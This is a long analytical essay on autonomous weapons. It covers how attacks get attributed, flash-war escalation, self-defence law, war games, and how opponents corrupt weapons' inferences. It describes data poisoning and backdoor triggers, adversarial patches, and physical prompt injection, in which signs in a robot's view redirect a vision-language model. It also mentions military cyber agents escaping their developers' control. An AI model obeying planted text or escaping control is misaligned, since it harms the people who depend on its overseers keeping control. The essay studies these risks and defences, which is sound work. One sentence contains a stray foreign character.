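Autonomous weapons also make it harder to tell an attack from an accident. A paper on The Forge, an Australian Defence website, argues that in a tense period people are likely to read a machine's error as a deliberate act. Its main example is the USS Vincennes shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. Everyone knew who had fired, but they disagreed about why. The United States called it an accident, while Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front. The crew could at least explain what they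 had believed. If an autonomous weapon had fired, its owner could truthfully say that nobody had chosen that target, but the other side would have even less reason to accept the explanation.

### AI agents that attack through networks

An attack through a computer network may leave no wreckage. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe AI agents that would plan and carry out military cyber operations by themselves. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one, but they argued that separate AI tools could already do most of the tasks involved. The weakest capability, they argued, was deciding reliably what to do once inside a network.

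Dubber and Lazar mainly worry that states could lose control of such agents, but the same features would make an attack hard to attribute. Copies of an agent could run on computers in many countries, so the location of an attacking machine would be poor evidence of who was behind it. A state might also give an agent to a proxy group so it could deny involvement.

Leaks would make imitation easier. After a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, the tools spread quickly to other attackers. Dubber and Lazar think someone could rebuild a leaked agent using only its model weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Finding a state's agent in a power company's computers would then no longer show that the state had sent it. The agent might also have escaped from its developers before anyone decided to use it.

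Dubber and Lazar also warn of a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed a state's leadership or cut the state off from the internet. They expect this to appeal to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Such a system would have to determine who was responsible just when the people who could check its answer were dead or out of contact.

In reply to the objection that AI agents are too brittle to work unsupervised, Dubber and Lazar argue that network traffic follows fixed protocols and carries labels, so software can interpret it more easily than a battlefield. That is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether an agent could attack, but the protocols and labels do not make attribution easier. A packet's labels can identify the last machine that sent it, and an attacker can route the packet through other people's machines.

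### An example with three explanations

Suppose a drone hits a fuel depot in a port during a crisis. Before examining the evidence, analysts think there is a 60% chance that rival A ordered the attack, a 10% chance that someone else was imitating A, and a 30% chance that it was an accident, such as a stray drone. They then find that the drone's model, route and radio signals all match A's earlier operations.

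The analysts estimate that the probability of seeing this signature is 0.8 if A was responsible, 0.8 if an imitator was, and 0.1 if it was an accident. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure, which gives 0.48, 0.08 and 0.03. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.59, gives the new probabilities. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a second piece of evidence that is hard to fake, such as an intercepted order from A's headquarters. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

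| Explanation | At the start | After the signature | After evidence that is hard to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A ordered it | 60% | 81% | 98% |
| Someone imitated A | 10% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Accident | 30% | 5% | 0.6% |

The signature makes an accident much less likely, but it does not help distinguish A from its imitator. A is still six times as likely as the imitator to be responsible, and further matching details would not change that ratio if an imitator could copy them just as well. If the government retaliated against A at this point, there would be a 19% chance that A had not ordered the attack.

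The result also depends on the starting probabilities, which come mostly from political judgment. Suppose the analysts know of a third state that would benefit from a war, and so begin with 50% for A, 30% for an imitator and 20% for an accident. The same signature then raises the probability of A to about 61% and of an imitator to 36%. The analysts could not learn which set of starting figures was right from a better camera on the drone's victim.

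The second piece of evidence separates the explanations because it would be very hard for an imitator to produce. Its probability is 0.5 if A is responsible and 0.05 under either of the other explanations, so finding it raises the probability that A is responsible from 81% to about 98%. If the analysts search and find nothing, that probability falls to about 70%, since a guilty A would have left such evidence half the time. Software might match the signature in seconds, but the search for an order could take days or weeks.

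### What the law of self-defence requires

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council has authorised it or they are acting in self-defence. A state that claims self-defence has to prove the facts that justify it. The law sets no numerical threshold for certainty, but courts have rejected evidence that many governments would find persuasive.

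The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not proved Iran fired the missile. Other mines found in the area carried serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, but the Court called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iran and Iraq were at war at the time, so Iraq was also a plausible author of the attacks. An 81% estimate based on a signature that others could copy would probably not be sufficient proof either.

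An honest mistake does not excuse the state either. Leys notes in the legal study *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020) that the Court treats the necessity of self-defence as a "strict and objective" requirement. On this reading, a state whose weapon fires in response to an attack that never happened has used force unlawfully, however convincing the sensor data looked.

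Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack has landed. Those who think it may, including Leys, usually rely on a formula from the nineteenth-century *Caroline* dispute, which requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The formula therefore allows a first strike when there is least time to check whether the threat is real.

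Leys identifies several ways in which autonomous weapons complicate these rules:

- **Proof.** Unless a Harpy has sent its data elsewhere, its strike destroys the evidence that might have justified it.
- **Proportionality.** If an attack threatens only a machine, killing people to stop it may be disproportionate.
- **The meaning of "armed attack".** The Court has distinguished between sending fighters and supplying weapons. It is therefore unclear whether a strike that no commander directly ordered would give the victim a right to self-defence.
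- **Responsibility.** A state may claim that its weapon malfunctioned or that someone hacked it, and that the strike was therefore not an act of the state.

Leys points out that leaders who want to avoid a war may welcome a technical fault as an explanation, because it lets them back down without appearing weak. But accepting that explanation would conflict with the principle that states and commanders answer for the weapons they use, and a state could falsely blame a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

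Despite these problems, Leys argues that autonomous weapons could make unlawful wars less likely if states adopted the right rules. A pilot who sees a missile radar lock on to their aircraft may have to shoot first to survive, but a drone can hold its fire until it is hit because losing it costs only money.

Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, is more restrictive. She argues that states may lawfully use such weapons in self-defence if people have programmed them properly and activate them in suitable circumstances. But she would exclude them from anticipatory self-defence, because that legal concept is vague and the weapons' behaviour is hard to predict.

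In practice the two positions are fairly close. Leys would also stop drone swarms from firing first, except when human life is in danger. The disagreement is over that exception, and Kleczkowska's caution seems justified when the target is a launcher with people around it. A weapon that attacks the launcher on a false alarm may kill those people and start the war it was meant to prevent. Shooting down the incoming missile protects the same lives with much less risk.

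### Intercepting and retaliating

A warship's radar cannot detect a sea-skimming missile until it comes over the horizon. If the radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile is 5 metres above it, this happens at roughly 28 km. If we round that to 30 km, a missile flying at 300 metres per second arrives in 100 seconds, and one at 900 metres per second arrives in about 33.

The crew has less time than that to decide. Suppose the ship's sensors need 10 seconds to establish a track, and its interceptor flies at 900 metres per second and has to meet the missile at least 5 km away. The slower missile reaches that distance after about 83 seconds. Tracking takes 10 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight takes nearly six, so the crew has about 68 seconds to decide. With the faster missile it has about 12 seconds, or three per missile if four arrive together.

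This is the best argument for automatic defences such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, both of which Kleczkowska counts as autonomous. The defenders can work out who fired a missile after stopping it, because a missile about to hit a ship is equally dangerous whether A fired it, an imitator fired it or a technician launched it by mistake. But they still have to be sure that it is a missile. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft that had been mistaken for missiles.

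Retaliation does depend on knowing who ordered the attack, but it has no comparable deadline. A state that strikes back after a week instead of a minute can still punish the attacker and deter another attack, and by then it may have the evidence to tell whether the attack came from A or its imitator.

Attacking the launcher is an intermediate case. If the launcher is about to fire again, the defenders have to act quickly, and its location matters more than who controls it. But the launcher may be in a third country, or an imitator may have placed it on A's side of the border hoping someone would bomb it.

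The claim that retaliation can wait is weakest for a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate. This fear was greatest with nuclear missiles in fixed silos, and it explains why the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes in 1983 to judge a missile warning that proved false. States have reduced the problem by putting missiles on submarines, which are hard to find. Dispersing conventional forces can similarly give a state time to investigate.

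### How a flash war would work

In a flash war, opposing automated systems would escalate a conflict by reacting to each other faster than people could intervene. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) suggest that this could begin with encounters between autonomous aircraft or submarines, or with automated replies to cyber attacks. In 2020, Leys knew of no real case, and Erskine and Miller also discuss it as a possibility.

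The mechanism is a feedback loop. If one side attacks with a force of 1 and each side then answers with 1.2 times the force it perceives, the first reply has a force of 1.2 and the second 1.44. After five replies from each side, the force is 1.2^10, or about 6.2. At 10 seconds per reply, this would take 100 seconds.

The force can grow even if neither side wants a bigger fight. If two systems were programmed to reply exactly in kind but their sensors overestimated every attack by 20%, the force would grow just as quickly. It grows whenever the product of the two sides' multipliers is more than 1. If both multipliers were 0.9, the force would fall to about a third of its original level after five exchanges.

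Leys gives the example of two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon, which drove the price of a textbook about flies up to $23.7 million. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but together they raised the price with every round.

Several things would slow down a war that began this way. One is that weapons run out, unlike pricing programs. Dubber and Lazar similarly argue that a rogue physical weapon can do only limited damage before it needs fuel and ammunition, whereas software can copy itself. Automated cyber attacks are therefore more likely than drone attacks to grow out of control, though this may not hold if the drones' owners keep sending more.

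People on either side can also break the loop. If one side's officers take an hour to approve each reply, five exchanges take at least five hours, however fast the opponent's software is. A flash war therefore requires both sides to automate their counterattacks. If they automate only missile interception, each successful interception removes a threat and gives the other side little to respond to, provided that the object was in fact a missile.

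### The stock-market comparison

The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares was down nearly a tenth at its lowest point, with much of the fall coming within minutes. US regulators found that a large automated sale of futures contracts in a nervous market had helped set off the crash. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, while many other buyers withdrew. Prices recovered most of the sudden loss within about half an hour.

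The crash shows that automated systems can produce a result none of their owners wanted, even when each system follows its instructions. The owners had tested their programs, but not against everyone else's. Armies would find such testing even harder, because they keep their software secret from their opponents.

Markets have safeguards against this kind of failure that hostile armies lack. The main futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to rise soon afterwards. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, which they could do because all the traders had agreed to their rules. Two hostile armies have no shared authority that can stop both at once, and the deaths they cause can't be reversed.

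The comparison is also a poor guide to how likely a flash war is. Trading programs are built to act on small price changes millions of times a day. A military system could go for years without meeting an opponent, and its owners have strong reasons to restrain it. The crash is good evidence that such a loop is possible, but the likelihood of a flash war depends on how many states let their systems counterattack unsupervised.

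### Evidence from war games

Some researchers doubt that machines make crises more dangerous. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the absence of a crew explains such differences in response.

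He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams. Each team acted as US military planners and had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

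None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three teams that lost a crew did. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, with one asking where to "bury the survivors". They still worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, so they proposed steps such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force. Among the teams that lost a crew, an army colonel said "the gloves are off", and two teams decided to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

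Seven teams are too few for statistical conclusions, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers. They chose among five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. This suggests that deaths alone don't explain the difference.

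These findings support the view that drones can give leaders a way out of a crisis, but they are less informative about flash wars. The participants were all connected to the US military, the drones had remote pilots, and Katunia never answered the teams' decisions, so the games measured a single reply rather than a series of exchanges. Most importantly, the restraint Lin-Greenberg found came from officers who had half an hour to argue about what a drone was worth. Software that counterattacks automatically would be as restrained only if someone had programmed it to be.

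Milder responses may also encourage more incidents. In another of his games, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a drone when they expected little retaliation. MIT SHASS reports that Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory in 2025, and NATO countries usually tried to shoot them down. When three Russian jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO countries intercepted them but did not shoot them down. Lin-Greenberg accepts that leaders may take more risks with drones, and says it is an open question what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

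The Forge argues that this risk-taking makes drones dangerous, citing three cases. In 2018, an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel shot it down and then bombed the base it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia helped calm the situation. In 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. President Trump ordered a strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States used cyber attacks instead. In 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on it.

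The cases show that drone incidents can become serious, but they do not refute Lin-Greenberg. Israel was responding to an intrusion, not to the loss of its own drone, and the fighting widened after it lost a crewed aircraft. The Global Hawk case fits his finding fairly well, since the United States chose the milder option. The Forge also has to infer from the actions of Iranian and Russian commanders that they took these risks because no crew was involved. The Global Hawk case does show the value of delay, because Trump could not have changed his mind if software had launched the strike as soon as the drone was lost.

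### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. Leys proposes four comparable safeguards for autonomous weapons in a crisis.

The first is that a swarm should take the first hit before it fires back. If a missile is likely to destroy 5–10% of the drones, they may try to evade it, but they must not fire at the missile or its launcher until it has exploded. Being hit is much better evidence of an attack than expecting to be hit. The ban on firing at the missile seems too strict, since destroying it would harm nobody if it has been correctly identified. The rule also works only when the defender can accept the loss. A ship with 200 people on board can't, which is why Leys makes an exception for threats to human life.

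The second safeguard is a switch between wartime and peacetime modes. In peacetime mode, the weapon could fire only in self-defence. Low-frequency radio carries very little data, but it could be used to signal to a submarine whether a war is in progress, even after an enemy had destroyed the satellites. Leys is thinking of cases like the Battle of New Orleans in 1815, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty.

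The third safeguard would be a timer, in case communications fail completely. A weapon that received no signal for 72 hours, for example, would return to its peacetime mode. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the signal and waiting. Leys accepts the risk because a weapon that wrongly holds its fire is less likely to break the law or restart a war than one that wrongly attacks. Neither the switch nor the timer would stop a flash war, because a false attack could put the switch in the wrong position and the timer's 72 hours is far too long.

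The fourth is a recorder, which Leys calls an "orange box" after the flight recorders in airliners. Before firing, the weapon would send its data to a friendly system, so that investigators could later check what it had detected. This would help a state prove self-defence or show that someone had tampered with its weapon. But the record would come too late to prevent the strike, and the transmission could be jammed or reveal the weapon's position.

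A more direct way to prevent a flash war is to limit automatic replies. A state could let its systems intercept missiles automatically but require a person to approve any attack on a launcher, a base or another country's network. This would interrupt the cycle of automatic attacks without an agreement with the opponent. Even a state that insisted on automatic counterattacks could make them smaller than the attack it perceived. If it answered with 0.8 times the force it perceived and its opponent answered with 1.2 times, the product would be 0.96, so each exchange would be slightly weaker than the last. The state would have to accept doing less damage than it suffered, which is hard to promise in a crisis, and harder if the opponent knows about the limit and exploits it.

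## How an opponent can corrupt a weapon's inferences

An opponent who expects a weapon to choose its own targets can try to control what the weapon concludes. Strom (2021), in the US Marine Corps thesis *Negative, suppression is VOID*, argues that soldiers will have to learn to deceive machines. Gunfire frightens enemy soldiers into taking cover, but machines feel no fear, so gunfire affects them only by damaging them.

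Adversarial manipulation means deliberately altering what a system learns from or senses so that it draws a false conclusion. An opponent can alter the weapon's training data, the scene in front of it, the signals it receives or, if it uses a language model, the text its sensors pick up. Any of these changes can hide a real target or create a false one. Hiding a target mainly protects the opponent's own forces, while a false target draws the strike onto something else, possibly civilians.

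### Poisoned training data

A neural network learns whatever associations its training examples contain, including any that an opponent has planted. In data poisoning, the opponent adds false examples or changes the labels on real ones. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of such methods, Kwik (2024) compares this to secretly changing a squad's training so that the soldiers always rush to the middle of any room with a red carpet. A network would just learn the pattern, whereas soldiers would ask their instructors the reason for it.

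An opponent can plant a hidden trigger, or "backdoor", in a weapon's network. The system works normally until the trigger appears, so tests will miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. In one experiment that Kwik describes, researchers poisoned a program that recognised numbers so that it answered "8" to any number if one extra pixel appeared in the bottom right corner of the picture. In a weapon, a trigger could make the system miss a tank or identify a bus as a target, and it would work on every weapon that used the same network.

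To corrupt a weapon's inferences, an opponent needs access only to something used in developing it, such as a public collection of images, a ready-made network that the developers adapt, or the people who label the pictures. Kwik notes that the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drones, and that an opponent can leave tampered files online for careless developers to collect. The Ukrainian module ZIR was developed using public data, which is one of the routes for tampering that Kwik considers, though nothing suggests that anyone poisoned that data.

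Poisoning is also a gamble, because the opponent usually cannot check whether it worked. Months may pass before the weapon flies, and by then its developers may have retrained it or discarded the tampered files.

### Decoys and altered surfaces

A decoy creates a false target by imitating whatever the sensor measures. In 1944, a US Army unit of about 1,100 men used inflatable tanks, recorded sounds and false radio traffic to impersonate much larger forces. A decoy for the radar-hunting Harpy would only have to transmit a signal within the stored limits. The opponent has to know roughly what the target profile contains, but can often guess this easily from the weapon's purpose. Hiding can be just as simple, since a crew can switch off its radar or park under trees.

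Neural networks have made another method possible, because a pattern too faint for a person to see can change a network's answer. Suppose a simplified network classifies an image as "tank" or "lorry". The image has 300 × 300 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 270,000 values on a scale from 0 to 1. The network multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, and "tank" leads by 2. An opponent then changes every value by 0.01, which is too little to see, in whichever direction favours "lorry". If the weights average 0.002 in size, the changes together shift the total by 270,000 × 0.002 × 0.01, or 5.4, and "lorry" leads by 3.4.

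Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about 0.01. A network can therefore handle ordinary camera noise but fail on a pattern calculated to fool it. Real networks are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in roughly this way. A person looking at the picture recognises shapes and context, which the changes leave intact.

An opponent with a copy of the network can calculate such a pattern precisely. Without a copy, the opponent has to build a substitute, calculate the pattern on that, and hope it also works on the real network. It often does, because networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar cues.

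These failures became widely known through laboratory demonstrations. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini's *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (2022) describes how a classifier labelled pictures of school buses as ostriches after researchers slightly altered them. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle that Google's classifier labelled "rifle" with about 90% confidence from many angles. Another team used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign, and a recognition system classified it as a speed limit sign.

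The altered buses were digital files, and an enemy would have to break into a weapon's computer to edit its camera images. The turtle and the stop sign were more relevant to weapons because they still worked when seen through a camera. Nobody can adjust every pixel on a real vehicle, so most physical attacks use a patch, a small area with a strong pattern. People can usually see the patch, even if they don't know what it is for.

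### False signals

Satellite navigation is a common target for spoofing. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals, and a transmitter within range can overpower these with false ones. The opponent has to know which signals the receiver uses, but doesn't need to know anything about the recognition software. Encrypted military signals are much harder to forge, though an opponent may be able to record and rebroadcast them.

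An opponent can送 a weapon to the wrong place by spoofing its position, without changing what its camera detects. This undermines the argument that autonomous weapons are acceptable if planners confine them to areas without civilians. For example, planners might allow a weapon to attack any lorry inside a military zone. If a false signal moves its search ten kilometres away, the weapon may correctly recognise a lorry and attack it, even though it belongs to a farmer.

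An opponent can hide a real target by giving it a false identity. Civilian ships and aircraft broadcast their identities without encryption, so a warship can transmit the identity of a merchant ship. A friendly aircraft's encrypted reply to an identification challenge is much harder to imitate, because the opponent needs the codes.

### Written instructions in the scene

Some robots plan their actions with a vision-language model, a network that takes pictures and text as input and answers in words. The model processes words in a picture together with its owner's orders and can't reliably separate the two. An opponent can therefore change the robot's plan by placing a sign in its view, an attack called physical prompt injection. The opponent needs only a message that the camera can pick up and some idea of the robot's task, not a copy of the model. The opponent might hide a target with a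 sign that marks the area off limits, or create a false target with one that directs the robot to another building.

Public accounts of the drones in Ukraine describe image recognition rather than language models, so this danger mainly concerns later designs.

### Recent tests with patches and camouflage

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a detector that finds cars in aerial images. They made patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof, and strips more than three metres long to lay around the car. The strips worked best in digital tests, cutting the detector's score for whether an object is present by up to 86%. The roof patch worked better in physical tests, cutting the score by about 66% to 80%. Woo and Lee had complete knowledge of the detector, which an enemy would rarely have.

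Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) set stricter conditions in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. Their decals could use only colours that a particular printer had produced, had to fit on one flat part of a vehicle, and had to work at a realistic resolution. If each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide. A pattern 256 cells wide then has about seven cells across each pixel, so the camera averages away the fine detail.

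Shrestha and colleagues compared each decal with a control of the same size. In simulation, no decal beat its control by more than 2.6 percentage points against any of the four object detectors, although some did better against programs that label an image pixel by pixel. A test with printed decals detected no effect, but it could not rule out the 12.1% success rate predicted by the simulation, because its upper limit was 13.3%.

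The controls also showed that much of the raw success against detectors came from simply having an object on the vehicle. Some published success rates may therefore overstate the effect of the calculated pattern, and an army might get part of the same benefit from a plain tarpaulin.

Other studies report stronger effects. In *ARMOR* (2026), a study on making aerial detectors more robust, a printed patch worked nearly as well as its digital version. But the researchers had too little space to drive real cars fast, so they tested motion blur on palm-sized models with pull-back motors. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66–73% for vehicle camouflage tested on a 1:18 scale model car. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing that reduces detection by drones while blending into its surroundings, and reports that it worked on eight detectors.

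The tests differed in distance, in what the attacker knew and in what counted as success, which could explain much of the disagreement. The results are good evidence that a printed pattern can disrupt a detector at close range, but none of the tests involved a weapon searching for targets in combat.

### Recent tests with written instructions

Attacks that use signs succeed more often. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its attacks worked in 70–98% of cases in simulated environments, without access to the model or knowledge of what its user would ask. *CHAI* (2025) found that printed text could also mislead a model controlling a real robotic vehicle.

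*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 messages on an object-sorting robot, varying the layout of the scene and the wording of the robot's orders. Some messages imitated signs, and others claimed to come from someone in authority. Simple defences worked well. Warning the model in its instructions was 75–100% effective, depending on the model, and a separate verification step was 85–100% effective. Masking all text before the model processed the picture stopped every attack.

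A weapon that ignored all writing would create a different danger, because some writing is meant to protect people. In 2022, civilians sheltering in a theatre in Mariupol wrote "children" in Russian in huge letters on the ground outside, and Russian aircraft bombed the theatre anyway. A weapon should take such a sign seriously, but an enemy could paint the same word beside an ammunition store.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) examines how models respond to misleading text. One model followed an advertisement that read "TURN RIGHT" and ignored a genuine "Road Closed" sign. In a simulated emergency where a drone had to choose a rooftop to land on, the researchers' software rejected misleading text after checking it against the people visible on the rooftops. A similar check would have been less useful at the Mariupol theatre, because the people were inside, out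 of view.

All these robots were slow or simulated, and the signs were close enough to read. A drone approaching from a kilometre away might not make out a sheet of paper until its last few seconds of flight, if at all.

### RAND's doubts about published attacks

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined whether an enemy could use such methods in a war. In its scenario, US forces use cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable vehicle that the enemy is trying to hide. The study concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because they are hard to design and carry out and simpler methods often work better.

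Their first experiment measured how much the enemy has to know. They trained a simple network that classified 73% of small test pictures correctly, then attacked it while varying how much information the attacker had.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The network itself | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
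| None of these | 18% |

Secrecy helped only a little in this test, but the attacker could alter every pixel. The researchers then moved outdoors and drove a Jeep through desert and woodland while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They designed patches with full knowledge of three detectors. Digital versions cut detection to nearly zero. Printed versions disrupted the detectors at low altitude, in some cases making the Jeep register as two objects, but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that patches might have to be at least as large as football fields to work against surveillance from far away.

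They add that a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would still fail once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, which would be often enough to track the vehicle. This assumes the patch's failures are independent from frame to frame, but in successive frames from one camera they tend to occur together.

The best evidence for simpler methods of attack comes from tests on software that identifies speakers by their voices. The software was right 82% of the time on normal recordings. A sophisticated attack reduced this to 70%, but ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Simple methods have weaknesses too. Simulated metal reflectors on top of vehicles cut a radar detector's performance score from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector restored the score to 56%. Reflectors also show up as bright spots that might attract a closer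 look.

RAND's conclusion applies only partly to autonomous weapons. A surveillance aircraft may stay hundreds of kilometres from the target, but a drone that dives at a vehicle gets close enough for its camera to resolve a roof patch. This matters only if the software classifies the target again on the way down. More importantly, the danger to civilians comes mainly from false targets that nobody reviews. In RAND's scenario, people review every apparent detection, and the study leaves decoys to future work.

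### Cheap deception without a human check

Critics of autonomous weapons agree with RAND that simple tricks work, but draw a more worrying conclusion. If nobody checks the result, an opponent doesn't need a sophisticated pattern. During the Vietnam War, the United States dropped sensors along jungle trails to direct its bombers. Communist soldiers led American aircraft to bomb empty jungle by driving animals past the sensors, leaving bags of urine near devices that detected people by smell and playing recordings of lorries beside microphones.

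An opponent may also have plenty of time to prepare. Alhajjar (2022) points out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article for a NATO research centre, that armies most want to send machines into enemy-held areas, where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings.

Deception can also endanger people neither side meant to involve. If an army disguises the heat of its tanks to resemble that of buses, the other side may widen its target profile to include anything as warm as a bus, which puts real buses at risk.

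These arguments are compatible with most of RAND's findings. RAND mainly asked how much new weakness neural networks add to a military system, and found less than many papers suggest. The critics ask how easily an opponent can mislead the whole weapon, including with methods that would have worked in 1944. Their question is more relevant to a weapon that strikes without review.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that people should act as a fail-safe, since nobody would mistake a slightly altered school bus for an ostrich. However, a person can catch a deception only with information that the deceiver has not also corrupted. In the Vietnam case, people took part in the operations, but many saw only what the sensors reported.

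### Human susceptibility to decoys

People have fallen for decoys throughout the history of war, even when they had time to think. In 1939, the captain of the German warship Admiral Graf Spee sank his own ship outside Montevideo, partly because false reports convinced him that a stronger British force was waiting for him. Later in the war, British agents sent Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb the wrong places, which according to Kwik included civilian neighbourhoods.

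People and machines have different weaknesses, however. A good inflatable tank can deceive both a person and an image classifier, but a drone's heat sensor may detect that it lacks the heat of a running engine. A faint calculated pattern misleads the classifier without changing the person's judgment. Combining people and machines therefore helps most when they rely on different evidence.

Soldiers also vary in ways that copies of a program do not, so one soldier may notice that a tank has left no tracks and warn the rest of the unit. A pattern that fools one drone will probably fool every drone with the same software until someone notices and updates the software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an update could take only hours, but say the time needed to notice the problem is highly variable.

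### Technical defences and their gaps

Using several types of sensor makes deception harder, because a printed patch does not imitate heat or a radar echo. A careful opponent can still build a decoy that imitates a target's appearance, heat and radar echo. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents an attack on detectors that combine visible and infrared images.

The software also has to combine the evidence sensibly. Zhang and colleagues examine a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but its software discarded the history of her movement each time it reclassified her. It did so at least six times in under six seconds, and so failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. No one was trying to deceive the car, but an opponent might exploit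 a similar flaw by making a weapon repeatedly reclassify a vehicle.

Sensors may also disagree. If the weapon then attacks based on one sensor's reading, an opponent needs to deceive only that sensor. If it holds fire, civilians are safer, but an opponent can prevent it from attacking by making the sensors disagree.

Robust training adds manipulated examples to the training data with their correct labels, so that the network learns to resist them. It works best against the kinds of manipulation the developers thought to include. *ARMOR* teaches a detector to rely on features of the object itself, but suggests that motion blur may make those features look different from the ones in training. Other defences reduce ordinary performance. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels before classification, attacks became much less effective, but accuracy on normal pictures dropped by 20%.

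Data provenance means keeping a record of where each image and label came from and who has handled it. The record makes training data harder to poison and helps developers remove suspect data later. It does not protect against a dishonest employee, or against genuine pictures of a scene that the enemy has staged. Retraining on images from the front also lets the enemy influence what the classifier learns.

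Asking a person to check the software's reasons may not solve the problem either. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which a program correctly labelled a slightly altered picture of a lorry, but its explanation for the label pointed only to the cloudy sky behind the lorry. An operator who relied on such explanations might reject a correct label, or accept a wrong one if the manipulation made its explanation look plausible.

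The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is building a red team, a group of specialists who attack a system before an enemy does. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a list of answers for prospective contractors, mentions exercises with ground and air vehicles. DARPA acknowledges that researchers have usually tested attacks under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. It says the risk to military systems remains largely unknown because nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told DARPA that armed forces have no well-developed way to assess the AI systems they already use.

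SABER could provide the evidence missing from the debate between RAND and the critics, if DARPA publishes enough of the results. But even a good red team can only show that particular attacks work or fail against one version of a system, and cannot prove that an enemy won't find another attack that works.

### Who answers for civilian deaths

Suppose a group hands out bags at a market, printed with a pattern that makes an enemy's automatic sentry gun classify them as rifles. The gun kills the people carrying them. Kwik uses a similar case to ask which side has carried out an attack in the legal sense. The answer matters because only an attacker has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

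The law of armed conflict traditionally favours the deceiver. It permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false signals. If a decoy causes a bomb to hit a house, the strike is still an attack by the side that dropped the bomb, which must allow for foreseeable deception.

The *Oslo Manual* of 2020, which sets out experts' views of the law, says that an opponent who interferes with a weapon takes on an attacker's duties if they choose its new target, or intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If the opponent only foresees indiscriminate strikes, those duties stay with the weapon's user, although the opponent may be breaching a general duty to spare civilians. Boothby similarly distinguishes a "parry", which turns violence away from its intended object, from taking over a weapon to use it oneself.

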